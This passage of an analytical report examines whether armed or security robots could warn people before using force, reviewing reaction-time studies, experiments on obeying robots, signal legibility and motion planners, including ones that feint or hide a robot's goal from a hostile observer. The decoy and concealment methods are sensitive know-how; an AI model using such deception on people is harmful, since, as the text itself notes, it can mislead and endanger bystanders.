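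Waiting is also dangerous when the person holds a gun at close range, as in Blair's classrooms, or when a possible victim is within reach. In Tucson in 2010, Officer Andrew Kisela shot Amy Hughes, who was holding a kitchen knife a few feet from her housemate. He had been there less than a minute, and two other officers held their fire. Another Lexipol article argues that if Hughes had meant to stab the housemate, Kisela probably could not have stopped her without deadly force. The housemate later said she had not felt in danger. Hughes survived, and in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue him, without deciding whether the shot was lawful.

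A man alone behind a locked door is at the other extreme. Someone holding a knife at a distance is a similar case if a barrier stands in the way and nobody else is within reach. The station is a mixed case because of the traveller on the bench.

Nobody seems to have counted police encounters by how long the officer could safely have waited, so the share of each kind is uncertain. Blair and colleagues cite an estimate that American police use force in 1.6% of their contacts with the public. In The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings, nearly six in ten of the people killed had a gun and about one in six had a knife. Some of those with guns had them in a pocket or a car rather than in their hand.

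Some encounters are urgent only because police chose when to start them. In Maryland, search warrants accounted for more than 90% of 8,249 tactical deployments between 2010 and 2014, and police could presumably have chosen another time or place for most of those searches. Officers sometimes have time to wait even in encounters that end in force. In Indianapolis, they recorded allowing extra time in about a third of such encounters.

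### What a faster machine could do with the time

A machine that reacts faster than a person could use its speed to shoot sooner, or to wait longer before deciding. It can safely wait for an attack to begin if

time to detect the attack + time to decide + time for its force to work < time from the attacker's first movement to the harm

Blair's officers took 0.39 seconds for the first two steps, including the trigger pull, and the suspects needed 0.38 seconds to fire. A robot that needed 0.1 seconds to process its camera images and another 0.1 seconds for its force to take effect would have 0.18 seconds to spare against the same suspects.

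This condition doesn't depend on the length of the warning. If the robot can stop an attack that begins in the first second, it can stop the same attack in the sixtieth, so it could keep warning a man with a gun for as long as he kept still. An officer in its place might not be able to stop the attack, so he has to weigh that risk against every extra second of warning. This is the best argument that faster reactions should lead to longer warnings, but it depends on several conditions that a robot may not meet.

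The robot's sensors must be accurate as well as fast. At 30 frames a second, 0.18 seconds gives it about five frames to distinguish a gun from a phone. Taylor's officers had much longer and still shot up to 64% of the men with phones. A robot that fires at the first twitch gives up the accuracy it could have gained by using its speed to observe for longer.

A longer warning also raises the chance of a sensor error. If a robot wrongly detects an attack once in every 1,000 seconds of watching, the risk that it uses force against someone who is standing still is 0.5% during a five-second warning and nearly 6% during a one-minute warning. The designer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate before lengthening the warning.

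Force may work too slowly or fail. Officers in the classrooms hit almost 90% of suspects but were hit themselves in half of the exchanges, and a real bullet often does not stop a person at once. A Taser would fail at least 20% of the time, however quickly the robot fired it. If the man is standing over the traveller with a knife, a robot that waits for his arm to move is relying on that one shot to work.

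The attack also has to begin with a movement the robot can see. A man with his thumb on a detonator may give no sign before the explosion.

A robot can lose this advantage if a person has to approve the force. A remote operator would need at least as long as officers do, 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, plus any delay in the video link. By then, the suspects in Blair's experiment would already have fired. An operator who can only stop the robot does not add this delay.

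## Do people understand and obey warnings from machines?

A warning that a robot can safely give for a minute is still useless if the person doesn't understand it or doesn't believe the robot will act. Some machines already confront people and tell them to stop or leave. With most of them, a person still decides whether to use force, so we have very little experience with machines that both make a threat and carry it out.

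### Machines that already challenge people

Knightscope, an American company that supplies robots to patrol industrial sites and logistics hubs, describes seven levels for handling an incident. At the lowest level, machines detect a possible intruder. Somebody may then try "talk-down", or persuading the person to stop or leave. A named human supervisor at the fifth level decides whether to escalate, and the supervisor's name is recorded. Only the top two levels, a licensed human guard (armed or unarmed) and the police, can use physical force. The company summed up this approach in July 2026 with the slogan "The human IS the loop" (*Why Our Security Agents Are Owners*). Its K7 robot patrols and deters people by being visible, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Force*, a trade notice from September 2026.

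The company may have commercial as well as principled reasons for this. A Proof News investigation, published by 404 Media in August 2026 as *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, found at least 21 American deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Several robot companies were rethinking their products, including by adding human guards.

A person usually controls both what a police drone says and any use of force. In American "drone as first responder" programmes, which began in Chula Vista, California, in 2018, a drone flies to an emergency ahead of the patrol cars. A remote pilot watches the video and can talk to the people below if the drone has a loudspeaker. These drones ordinarily carry no weapon, so any force comes from officers on the ground. A man with a knife would hear a voice from above without knowing who was speaking, whether the speaker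 could see him, or whether anyone would hear his answer.

Sentry guns come closest to a machine that threatens and then shoots. Samsung's SGR-A1, which South Korea developed in the 2000s for its border with the North, could challenge an intruder to give a password, and accounts differ on whether it could fire without a human order. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, built a turret called the Super aEgis II, which could broadcast a warning in Korean that it would shoot unless the person turned back. The first version could fire by itself. Customers asked for safeguards, and by 2015 the company's engineers said the turret fired only after an operator entered a password and gave the order. But it could still technically fire without an operator, and outsiders know little about how its buyers have set it up since.

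### How people judge a robot that uses force

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and several colleagues have studied what the public thinks of an armed guard robot. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) showed people recruited online a two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot checks two men's badges and lets them in. It refuses a third man and tells him to go to the main security facility. He looks confused and walks towards the robot, which gives him a final warning. When he comes closer still, trying to scan his badge again, the robot shines a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covers his eyes and retreats.

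The researchers wrote the scene so that viewers could not be sure whether the robot or the man was at fault. The scene shows how a warning can fail. The man did what a visitor with a valid badge might well do if he thought the scanner had misread it, but a robot that tracks only his distance from the gate cannot distinguish this from defiance.

Among the 200 viewers in that study, women trusted the robot more than men did. In *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020) showed 316 people a similar video and found that trust also varied with viewers' agreeableness and how close to perfect they expected automated systems to be.

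Later experiments varied the robot. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and his team divided 320 people among eight versions, combining two levels of reliability with four statements of the robot's purpose. Reliability affected both *trust*, meaning willingness to be vulnerable to the robot, and *trustworthiness*, meaning belief that it is competent, well-meaning and principled. The stated purpose affected trustworthiness.

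Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024), in *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, also found that stated intent affected trust itself. They varied how much authority a robot had to make its own decisions and whether its stated aim was benevolent or self-protective. The 340 participants trusted the robot more when they read that it was benevolent. The effect depended on the robot's authority, and the team concluded that stated intent may matter most when the robot is free to choose whether to act on it. This makes sense, because an observer can learn little from the good intentions of a robot that only carries out someone else's orders.

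In both experiments, participants were more willing to see the robot used by the military than in public places.

None of these experiments measured whether people obey. The participants watched from a safe place, and in the 2019 study they could replay the video as often as they liked. The man who received the warning was acting. People who trust a robot also don't always obey it. A man who intensely distrusts a robot may drop his knife because he is afraid of it, while someone who thinks the robot is benevolent may keep walking because he assumes it would never hurt him. The results are therefore useful mainly for predicting whether the public would accept an armed robot.

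### When a robot blocks the door

The closest behavioural test took place at a university building in Sydney. On two Sunday afternoons, researchers placed a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, in front of one of the exits. It told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, 30 metres away. The people leaving the building learned about the experiment only afterwards. They could easily walk around the robot and press the button that opened the door.

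In the calmer version, the robot held a sign and repeated its instruction, and 29 of 37 people (78%) used the other exit. In the more aggressive version it had no sign. If someone kept coming, it rose higher and spread its arms, moving faster if the person was approaching faster. People rated this robot more aggressive (2.35 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for the calmer one), but only 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed it.

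The safest reading is that the display gave no sign of increasing obedience. The result does not prove that it backfired. If both versions worked equally well, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance roughly 8% of the time. The calm robot also had the sign, which may have made its claim more believable. The aggressive robot spread its arms only at people who had already ignored the first instruction, so the gesture cannot have discouraged anyone who would have turned back at once, though it may have made some who were hesitating more determined to continue.

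The researchers suggested that people obeyed because they trusted the robot, and cited the finding that those who obeyed had felt safer. But on the questionnaire's safety scale, 5 meant "extremely unsafe", so the obedient group's higher score could mean that they felt less safe, which would support the opposite explanation.

At least six in ten people obeyed an unfamiliar robot that had shown no proof of its authority. However, they only had to walk 30 metres, and the robot's command came with no threat or warning about refusing.

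In *Politeness Counts* (2022), Inbar and Meyer reported four experiments in which people looked at pictures or animations of a guard controlling access to a place. The guard's politeness strongly affected their impressions, and it made no difference whether the guard was a robot or a human. These were again the opinions of onlookers. But adding "please" to "Put the knife down, or I will use the Taser" lengthens the warning by only a fraction of a second and doesn't change its condition or consequence.

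Studies of other kinds of robot have produced conflicting results on threats. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025) cites one study in which people complied more when a robot used coercive language than when it offered a reward. In another, by Jois and Wagner, people complied less when a robot administered punishments, and may not have accepted its authority to punish. Giving a robot more authority increased compliance in one experiment but reduced it in another, by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat. Saunderson told Popular Science (*Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*) that the men in that experiment may have felt threatened by a robot in charge, but he called this speculative.

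Most of these experiments involved persuasion, advice or dull tasks, where a refusal had few consequences. The man in the station may have much stronger reasons both to refuse and to obey, so it is hard to guess from this research whether he would obey.

### The missing experiment

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had a robot warn people face to face that it would use force if they disobeyed. Ethics is probably one reason. The Sydney researchers pointed out that aggressive robots may frighten participants, so most teams avoid even mild risks.

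Two recent studies address related questions. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), people who thought their experiment was over waited in a room, and a short or a tall robot rolled in with a tablet. A request on the tablet invited them to volunteer for a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers counted how many questions they agreed to answer. This measured compliance in person, but with a request that people knew they could refuse. *Rewarding Trust* (2025) measured public acceptance of, and trust in, a security robot that could offer rewards.

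McClurg's own experiment included an attacker, though only in virtual reality. For five minutes, young men played a gunman in a copy of a real school, with instructions to shoot as many people as they could. In some versions, a robot predicted where the gunman was going and raced to get in front of him.

| Version | Average number of simulated victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot in front of the gunman | 32.1 |
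| Robot with siren and flashing lights | 29.2 |
| Robot with siren, flashing lights and smoke | 18.8 |

Adding the siren and lights to the robot made no statistically significant difference to the number of victims (p = 0.39). Players looked at the robot about a third more, but this increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Adding smoke reduced the number of victims by a further 36%, and this reduction remained significant after the correction.

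The smoke worked by blocking the gunman's view, so nobody had to understand or obey it. The siren got some attention but conveyed no demand or threat. The robot did not speak, and the players had no reason to surrender, since they faced no danger and the researchers had told them to keep shooting. The experiment therefore could not measure how many of them a warning would have dissuaded, and it is not good evidence that warnings fail against determined attackers.

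### Following a machine into danger

People can also obey a machine too readily. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led volunteers to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers opened the meeting room door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by.

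*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) recounts a study in which all 26 people in the main experiment followed a robot in an emergency, including those it had earlier led by a roundabout route. With so few people, the true rate among similar people could be as low as about 87%. In smaller variations with other volunteers, some followed the robot even when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency and directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

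The Georgia Tech team thought the robot became an authority figure to people under time pressure. Several participants said its illuminated sign made it seem legitimate. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered less worrying explanations. The volunteers may have guessed there was no fire, followed the robot to be polite, or thought the experiment required it. Most were students, who may be unusually comfortable with technology.

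Booth's team tested trust by parking a small remote-controlled robot outside Harvard dormitories, beside signs telling residents not to let strangers in, and having it ask passers-by to open the door. Three of 16 people who were alone did so, compared with ten of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people on their own let it in.

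Fifteen participants, counting each group as one, identified the robot as a possible bomb, and 13 of those helped it anyway. Some of the 13 may not have thought of a bomb until the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked everyone who had helped what concerns they'd had. The researchers counted fears mentioned then as well as during the encounter. The effect of the cookies is clearer, and it suggests that a cheap logo can make a machine seem to have a right to be there. An attacker could similarly use a fake police robot to give false warnings.

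These results look inconsistent with Sydney, where between a fifth and two-fifths of people ignored the robot. Perhaps people follow a machine when it seems to be helping them do what they already want. The robot in the fire offered people the way out they wanted, while the one in Sydney stood in front of the nearest door, which people wanted to use.

If that explanation is right, the man in the station may disregard a robot that tells him to give up his knife, while the traveller, who wants to be safe, may do whatever it tells her. If the robot has misjudged where the man is heading and tells her to run towards the stairs, obeying could put her in his path.

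### Do people recognise a robot's signals?

A person who wants to obey still has to work out what the machine's signal means. In June 2026, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues tested this in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*. Their mobile robot signalled either with only strips of coloured lights or through a small humanoid robot, mounted on its base, that could speak, point and turn its head. It gave five messages: it was working normally, was trying to get attention, was about to turn, had an error, or could not get past an obstacle.

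The 97 people who watched videos of the robot online interpreted 65% of the messages correctly, compared with only 35% for the 139 visitors who saw it in person at a Munich museum. Accuracy dropped most for the lights. Visitors saw them from different angles and with more distractions, although the team had screened off the area and told everyone to watch the robot. A traveller in a busy station who wasn't expecting a signal would probably do worse.

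| Message | Speech and gestures | Lights only |
|---|---|---|
| Wants attention | 85% | 39% |
| Is about to turn | 77% | 33% |
| Has an error | 91% | 77% |

These rates for single messages are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. Speech and gestures scored 55% overall, but with 54% giving the intended answer on the obstacle message, the five rates would average about 61% even if nobody had recognised the message for normal working. The overall scores may count unanswered questions as mistakes. If so, some of the drop from the website to the museum would come from visitors skipping questions, and the true gap would be smaller than 30 percentage points.

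Comparing words with lights is more useful for designing a warning. Only a third of people understood from a moving yellow light, modelled on a car's indicator, that the robot was about to turn. The light seems to have lost much of its meaning away from a car, just as a soldier's raised fist meant little to many Iraqi drivers. About three-quarters of people understood when the small robot turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left".

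A flashing red light did better because people already associate red with trouble, but in this experiment it meant that something was wrong with the robot. If a security robot flashed red at the man with the knife, he might conclude that it had broken down. None of the messages told people that the robot was about to do something to them, so the recognition rate for an actual threat is unknown.

### People whom a warning may not reach

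In September 2017, police in Oklahoma City confronted Magdiel Sanchez, who was holding a metal pipe outside his home. Officers shouted at him to drop it. He was deaf, and neighbours called out that he could not hear. One officer fired a Taser and another fired a gun, and Sanchez died. A louder warning from a machine would not have helped him, but a machine might have helped if it could recognise the neighbours' shouts or pass them to a remote operator.

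One comparison by Schreiter's team suggests how much a deaf person would understand of a talking robot's message. In the obstacle scene, the small robot pointed at the object in its way and asked people to clear it. With speech and gestures, 54% chose the intended answer, that an error had occurred. With gestures alone, only 28% did, and some people thought the robot just wanted attention. With only a red light, 77% chose the intended answer.

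The light's advantage is partly an effect of the questionnaire, which offered no answer such as "its path is blocked". Someone who understood the spoken request could reasonably have chosen "tried to get attention" and been marked wrong. But this doesn't explain why the score halved when the speech was removed. Gestures that seem clear alongside words may be ambiguous without them, so a designer who wants to reach deaf people cannot rely on the gestures that accompany a spoken warning. A screen showing the warning in large text would help only people who can see it, read the language and have time to look away from the threat.

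Language is a more common barrier. Roughly one in twelve people over the age of four in the United States speak English less than very well. A robot can store a warning in dozens of languages, far more than most officers speak, but it has to choose which to use. Each version takes three or four seconds, so giving the warning in five languages would take 15 to 20 seconds. If the man says anything, the robot could start with the language he uses.

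People who are drunk or on drugs may hear every word of a warning and still not act on it. Psychologists have long argued that alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most noticeable. If so, a siren and a strobe would be a poor addition to a spoken warning, since a drunk person might notice the noise and glare but miss the instructions for making them stop.

Someone in a mental health crisis may misunderstand both where a warning comes from and what it means. A person who is already hearing voices has little reason to believe that one coming from a drone is real. Officers with crisis training ask simple questions, and a remote operator can do the same through a loudspeaker to find out whether the person has understood. Repeating the same sentence, as the robot in Sydney did, doesn't reveal why the person has not moved.

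None of these experiments tested robot warnings on people who were deaf, drunk or in crisis. Gallimore's team also dropped four people for failing attention checks or making little effort, and Schreiter's dropped three of the 100 people in its online survey for failing both attention checks. Excluding such people is good practice in a survey, but in a railway station people who aren't paying attention are among those most likely to miss a warning.

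## How can a machine's movements reveal its intentions, and at what cost?

A robot that moves towards someone reveals something about its plans, even if it has no loudspeaker or lights. Movement can reach a deaf man or a visitor who speaks no English, and the robot can signal while it travels, without taking three or four seconds to say a sentence first. However, the most direct route is often ambiguous. If the man with the knife is ahead and to the right, and the traveller is ahead and to the left, neither can be sure at first which of them the robot is approaching.

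Movement also conveys less than a spoken warning. By swerving to the right, the robot may show that it is approaching the man, but not that it will stop if he puts down the knife. Movement can rarely convey such a condition, and without one the robot is only announcing what it will do, not warning him.

### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) introduced the distinction between legible and predictable motion. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

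These two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. A direct reach is predictable, but at first the hand could be going for either cup. If the hand swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner which cup the robot is reaching for, but someone who already knew the goal would not have expected the detour.

The conflict disappears when an efficient path fits only one goal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) gives the example of a corridor, where a robot driving efficiently towards one end cannot be heading for the other. A detour also doesn't help when a robot is reaching for the middle of three cups in a row. The direct reach is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the other cups.

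### How a robot can estimate an observer's guess

To choose a legible path, the robot needs a model of how people guess. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. The observer looks at the path so far and favours the goal for which that path makes the most sense:

P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

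- S is the robot's starting point, Q is its current position, and G is one of its possible goals.
- P(G | S→Q) is the observer's confidence in goal G after seeing the path from S to Q.
- P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, such as its length.
- V(Q→G) and V(S→G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S.
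- Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. If the goals seemed equally likely at first, the observer only has to compare how much progress the robot has made towards each one.

Suppose the robot starts at (0,0), the man is at (3,4) and the traveller is at (−3,4), with distances in metres, so both are five metres from the robot. The robot's goal is to reach the man, and cost is path length. It can head straight for him or first move one metre sideways to (1,0).

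| | Straight path | Sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards the man after one metre | 1.00 m | 0.53 m |
| Progress towards the traveller after one metre | 0.18 m | −0.66 m |
| Observer's confidence that the goal is the man | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Length of the whole path | 5.00 m | 5.47 m |

For the straight path, the observer's confidence is exp(1.00) / (exp(1.00) + exp(0.18)), or about 0.69. The robot that moves sideways closes only about half as much distance to the man, but it also moves away from the traveller, which raises the observer's confidence to 0.77. This robot's whole path is about 9% longer.

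A robot on the straight path would produce the same confidence of 0.77 after about 1.4 metres. At one metre per second, the detour lets people recognise the goal about 0.4 seconds sooner, but the robot reaches the man about half a second later. That delay is much shorter than the time it takes to speak a sentence, but the detour is a poor choice if the robot's arrival is what will protect the traveller.

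Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by averaging the observer's confidence in the true goal over time, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, G* is its true goal, and f(t) is the weight. A typical choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily to zero. Both integrals run from 0 to T. If the robot moves at a constant one metre per second, the straight path in the example scores about 0.77 and the path with the detour scores about 0.81.

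These figures are for an attentive observer. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by dividing the costs by a number, λ, which is 1 in this example and larger for people who are texting, talking or carrying something. With λ = 4, the observer's confidence after one metre would be only 0.55 on the straight path and 0.57 with the detour, so the same extra 9% would bring almost no benefit. The traveller with headphones may be closer to this case.

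### How planners limit the detour

A planner that maximised the legibility score alone could send the robot on absurd detours. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in a simple case with two goals, the score keeps rising as the path bends further away from the wrong goal, without limit. They therefore set a maximum cost, β, and had the planner look for the most legible path within it. In the station, a limit of 5.5 metres would let the robot move one metre sideways but not two, which would lengthen the path to 6.1 metres.

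They also tested whether people benefit from larger detours. In an online experiment with 297 usable responses, each person watched one of seven videos of a moving dot and stopped it when they thought they knew the goal. People did better as the detour grew, up to a β of 40 but not beyond that. (This cost was based on squared speed, so 40 is not a distance.) In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the widest detour were less confident about the goal than those who saw the one at 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. A security robot that swings too wide may look as if it is leaving or has broken down.

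Another method is to subtract a penalty for cost from the legibility score. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, apply this to plans made up of separate actions, such as loading a truck or stacking blocks, so it could also suit a program that never moves through space. A standard planning program first generates up to 200 different plans that reach the goal. The method then selects the plan with the highest value of

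legibility − γ × length of the plan

where γ sets how heavily length counts. Averaged over nine standard sets of planning problems, the results compare with the shortest plan as follows:

| Penalty γ | Legibility | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 times | 2.09 times |
| 0.01 | 1.16 times | 1.36 times |
| 0.1 | 1.01 times | No longer |

Without a penalty, plans were about twice as long on average, and three to six times as long in some block-stacking and delivery problems. Some of them contained loops of actions that raised the score without advancing the task. The heaviest penalty removed the extra length but also almost all of the extra legibility.

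The results for individual tasks differed widely from these averages. When the observer could see every action and there was no penalty, plans for a set of problems called "campus" became 32% more legible and 10% longer. In a grid-navigation set, plans became only 3% more legible and 35% longer. A designer therefore can't assume that a value of γ will produce the same trade-off in a different setting. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility with a simulated observer and did not test the plans on people.

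Planners have also become more flexible since 2013. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) describes a shift from hand-written cost functions towards models that learn how people infer goals. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a planner with adjustable legibility, so a robot could in principle move more clearly in a crowd and more efficiently in an empty hall. So far the planner has been tested only on simulated reaching tasks, without human observers.

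### Do people coordinate faster with a legible robot?

The best evidence that people can read a robot's intentions from its movements comes from a laboratory experiment modelled on a tea shop. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people prepare orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people recognised the right one 33% sooner if the robot moved legibly than if it moved predictably, and this held for 17 of the 18 participants.

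However, they did not finish the order significantly sooner. In the video, some people identified the cup early but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to check. When the cups were far apart, legible motion did not help people recognise the right cup sooner either, because the direct reach was already clear. For a warning, the useful measure is when people act, because a traveller who checks again before leaving her bench may lose the time that legible motion gained her.

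Some of the robot's movements in the tea shop came from a planner that only avoided collisions, and these paths were erratic. One participant felt that the robot had "tricked" them, and another thought that it had its own agenda. Illegible motion can therefore make a robot seem hostile even when nobody designed it to deceive.

Legible motion can also help someone who shares control of a robot. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 people guide a robot arm that was also predicting which object they wanted. When the arm's movements revealed its prediction, people understood it better and put in less effort than when it took the most direct path. Legible motion might likewise help a remote operator see early that a security robot had picked out the wrong person.

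Goyal and colleagues ran two studies, each with 45 people who repeatedly met a robot in a hallway. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass them on than when it signalled its destination. This worked particularly well when the robot updated its choice as they moved. In the second study, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

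This result may be the most useful one for bystanders. The traveller on the bench needs to know whether the robot will come past her, and on which side, so that she can keep out of its way. She may not need to know that it is going to the man, so a robot that makes only its final destination obvious may be conveying the wrong information. But nobody in these experiments was under threat, and none of the robots was about to use force.

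### Planning for friends and enemies at once

So far the robot has had every reason to make its intentions clear. But if the man with the knife intends to attack, a path that reveals the robot's destination early also helps him prepare. The robot may then try to move in a way that the traveller understands but the man misunderstands.

Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, turn this into a planning problem. Each observer has a motive, M, between −1 and 1. A fully friendly observer has a motive of 1 and a fully hostile one −1, and values in between count for less. Each observer can also see only part of the area. The robot should choose the path that maximises

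sum over friendly observers of M × L + sum over hostile observers of |M| × (1 − L)

where L is the legibility score of the part of the path that the observer can see. If an observer never sees the robot, L is 0.

Since |M| equals −M for a hostile observer, the objective simplifies to the sum of M × L over everyone, plus a constant. It therefore produces a compromise between two people only if they have different views. If they have the same view and their motives are 1 and −1, their terms cancel out and every path is equally good. If their motives are 1 and −0.25, the robot should move just as legibly as if the hostile person were not there.

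The team's program, DUBIOUS, starts with a straight line and repeatedly alters it. Against a hostile observer, it can use a *decoy* strategy, in which the robot first heads for a false goal and turns towards the real one late, or an *avoidance* strategy, in which the robot stays out of the observer's sight as far as possible.

The following simulated results show how legible the true goal was to each observer. A good path scores high for the friendly observer and low for the hostile one.

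| Situation | Path | Friendly observer | Hostile observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile observer | Straight | None present | 0.440 |
| | Decoy | None present | 0.266 |
| | Avoidance | None present | 0 |
| Partly overlapping views | Straight | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| | Decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| | Avoidance | 0.540 | 0 |
| Friendly view inside hostile view (motives 1 and −0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 |
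| | Decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
| Hostile view inside friendly view (motives 0.25 and −1) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| | Decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

When the views overlapped only partly, the robot could inform its friend without informing its enemy. When one view lay entirely inside the other, the decoy made the robot harder to read for both observers by almost the same amount.

In the first of these cases, with motives of 1 and −0.25, the decoy scored worse than a straight line on the team's own objective, about 0.54 compared with 0.57. This could happen because DUBIOUS uses a related cost function that rewards movement towards the false goal, rather than maximising the objective directly. It therefore gave up too much clarity for a friend in order to slightly mislead a minor enemy.

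An observer's limited view matters even when there is no enemy. In one test, the only observer was friendly but couldn't see the whole area. The path that would have been most legible with a full view curved out of the observer's sight and scored 0.333, less than the 0.440 of a straight line. DUBIOUS kept the robot in view for longer but scored only 0.452. A robot meant to reassure the traveller should probably first make sure that she can see it.

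A decoy is most effective when the possible goals lie in opposite directions. In that test, the simulated enemy was nearly certain of the wrong goal about halfway along the path and did not switch to the right one until roughly three-quarters of the way. The legibility score for the true goal fell from 0.676 on the straight path to 0.234 on the decoy path.

### Hiding a plan as well as a path

A robot or program can also control what observers learn by choosing its actions. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) describes a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can scan barcodes that identify the factory, but a hostile observer cannot tell the packages apart.

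If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still has four possible pairs to choose from. If it takes both from factory A, only one pair is possible, and the friend knows exactly what the truck is carrying. The enemy has learned nothing in either case. Kulkarni and colleagues measure this with the *goal difference*:

(goals the enemy still considers possible − goals the friend still considers possible) / (n − 1)

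where n is the number of possible goals at the start. The plan with both packages from factory A scores (6 − 1) / 5, or 1, which is the maximum. The mixed plan scores (6 − 4) / 5, or 0.4.

The method can also guarantee a minimum level of secrecy. If the enemy still has at least k equally likely goals to choose from, even a perfectly rational enemy has at most a 1/k chance of picking the right one. If the friend has at most j goals to choose from, the friend's chance is at least 1/j. In three sets of more complex planning problems, the average goal difference was between 0.24 and 0.36, so the truck's perfect score is unusual.

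The guarantee depends on the friend having a source of information that the enemy lacks. Kulkarni and colleagues note that no balancing is possible if both observers have the same sensors, or if the planner doesn't know what their sensors can detect. In the station, a robot can send its plan to a remote operator or to a police officer's radio without the man learning anything. But the traveller has no radio and, like the man, relies on her eyes and ears, so almost anything the robot shows her will be visible to him too.

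### When the observer model is wrong

All these methods depend on models of what people will infer, and real people only roughly match those models. Dragan and Srinivasa tested legible and predictable movements on 432 people, using videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB and a human. People recognised the goals of legible movements sooner, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in their scores.

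People did not find HERB's supposedly predictable path more predictable. When the researchers asked five other people how they expected the robot to reach for an object, each gave a different answer. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. If people can't agree on what an efficient reach looks like, they will also interpret departures from it differently. The problem would be worse with a man who is drunk or in a mental health crisis, who may interpret any movement by the robot as an attack.

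A feint needs an even more accurate model, because the robot has to predict a specific mistake. Yammanuru and colleagues tested theirs only on simulated observers, who stood still in a flat area without obstacles and used the same formula for guessing as the planner. The results show that a robot could mislead someone who guesses this way, but not that it would mislead a real attacker.

### Who is hostile, and who else is watching?

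DUBIOUS also requires each observer's motive as an input, which an officer facing a man with a knife often doesn't know. If the robot is uncertain, it can use the average motive, because each person's motive multiplies their legibility score. A stranger who has an 80% chance of being harmless (M = 1) and a 20% chance of being an attacker (M = −1) has an average motive of 0.6, so the robot should move legibly.

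If hiding intentions from an attacker is worth as much as revealing them to an innocent person, concealment would make sense only when the other party is more likely than not to be an attacker. If hiding them is worth more, concealment could make sense at a lower probability. But in the earlier checkpoint example, about 100 harmless drivers failed to stop for every bomber, so hiding the soldiers' intentions from a bomber would have to be worth more than 100 times as much as making them clear to one innocent driver.

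Even a correct judgement about the man doesn't protect the traveller from the decoy. Suppose the robot in the station feints by moving one metre left to (−1,0) before turning towards the man. After that metre, an observer would be 77% confident that the robot was heading for the traveller. The robot would have to travel another 1.4 metres before the observer considered the two goals equally likely again. The whole path would be 6.66 metres, 33% longer than the direct one, compared with 9% for the honest detour.

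During those seconds, the traveller sees a security robot that seems to be coming for her. She may freeze or run, possibly towards the man. The man may also conclude that the robot is trying to get her out of his reach and grab her first, in which case the feint would have caused the attack it was meant to prevent. The legibility scores don't capture these reactions because they measure only what people believe about the robot's goal.

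Avoidance does not give the traveller a false belief, but a robot that approaches from behind a pillar gives the man no chance to see it and put down the knife. If the traveller is in the same part of the station, she gets no warning either.

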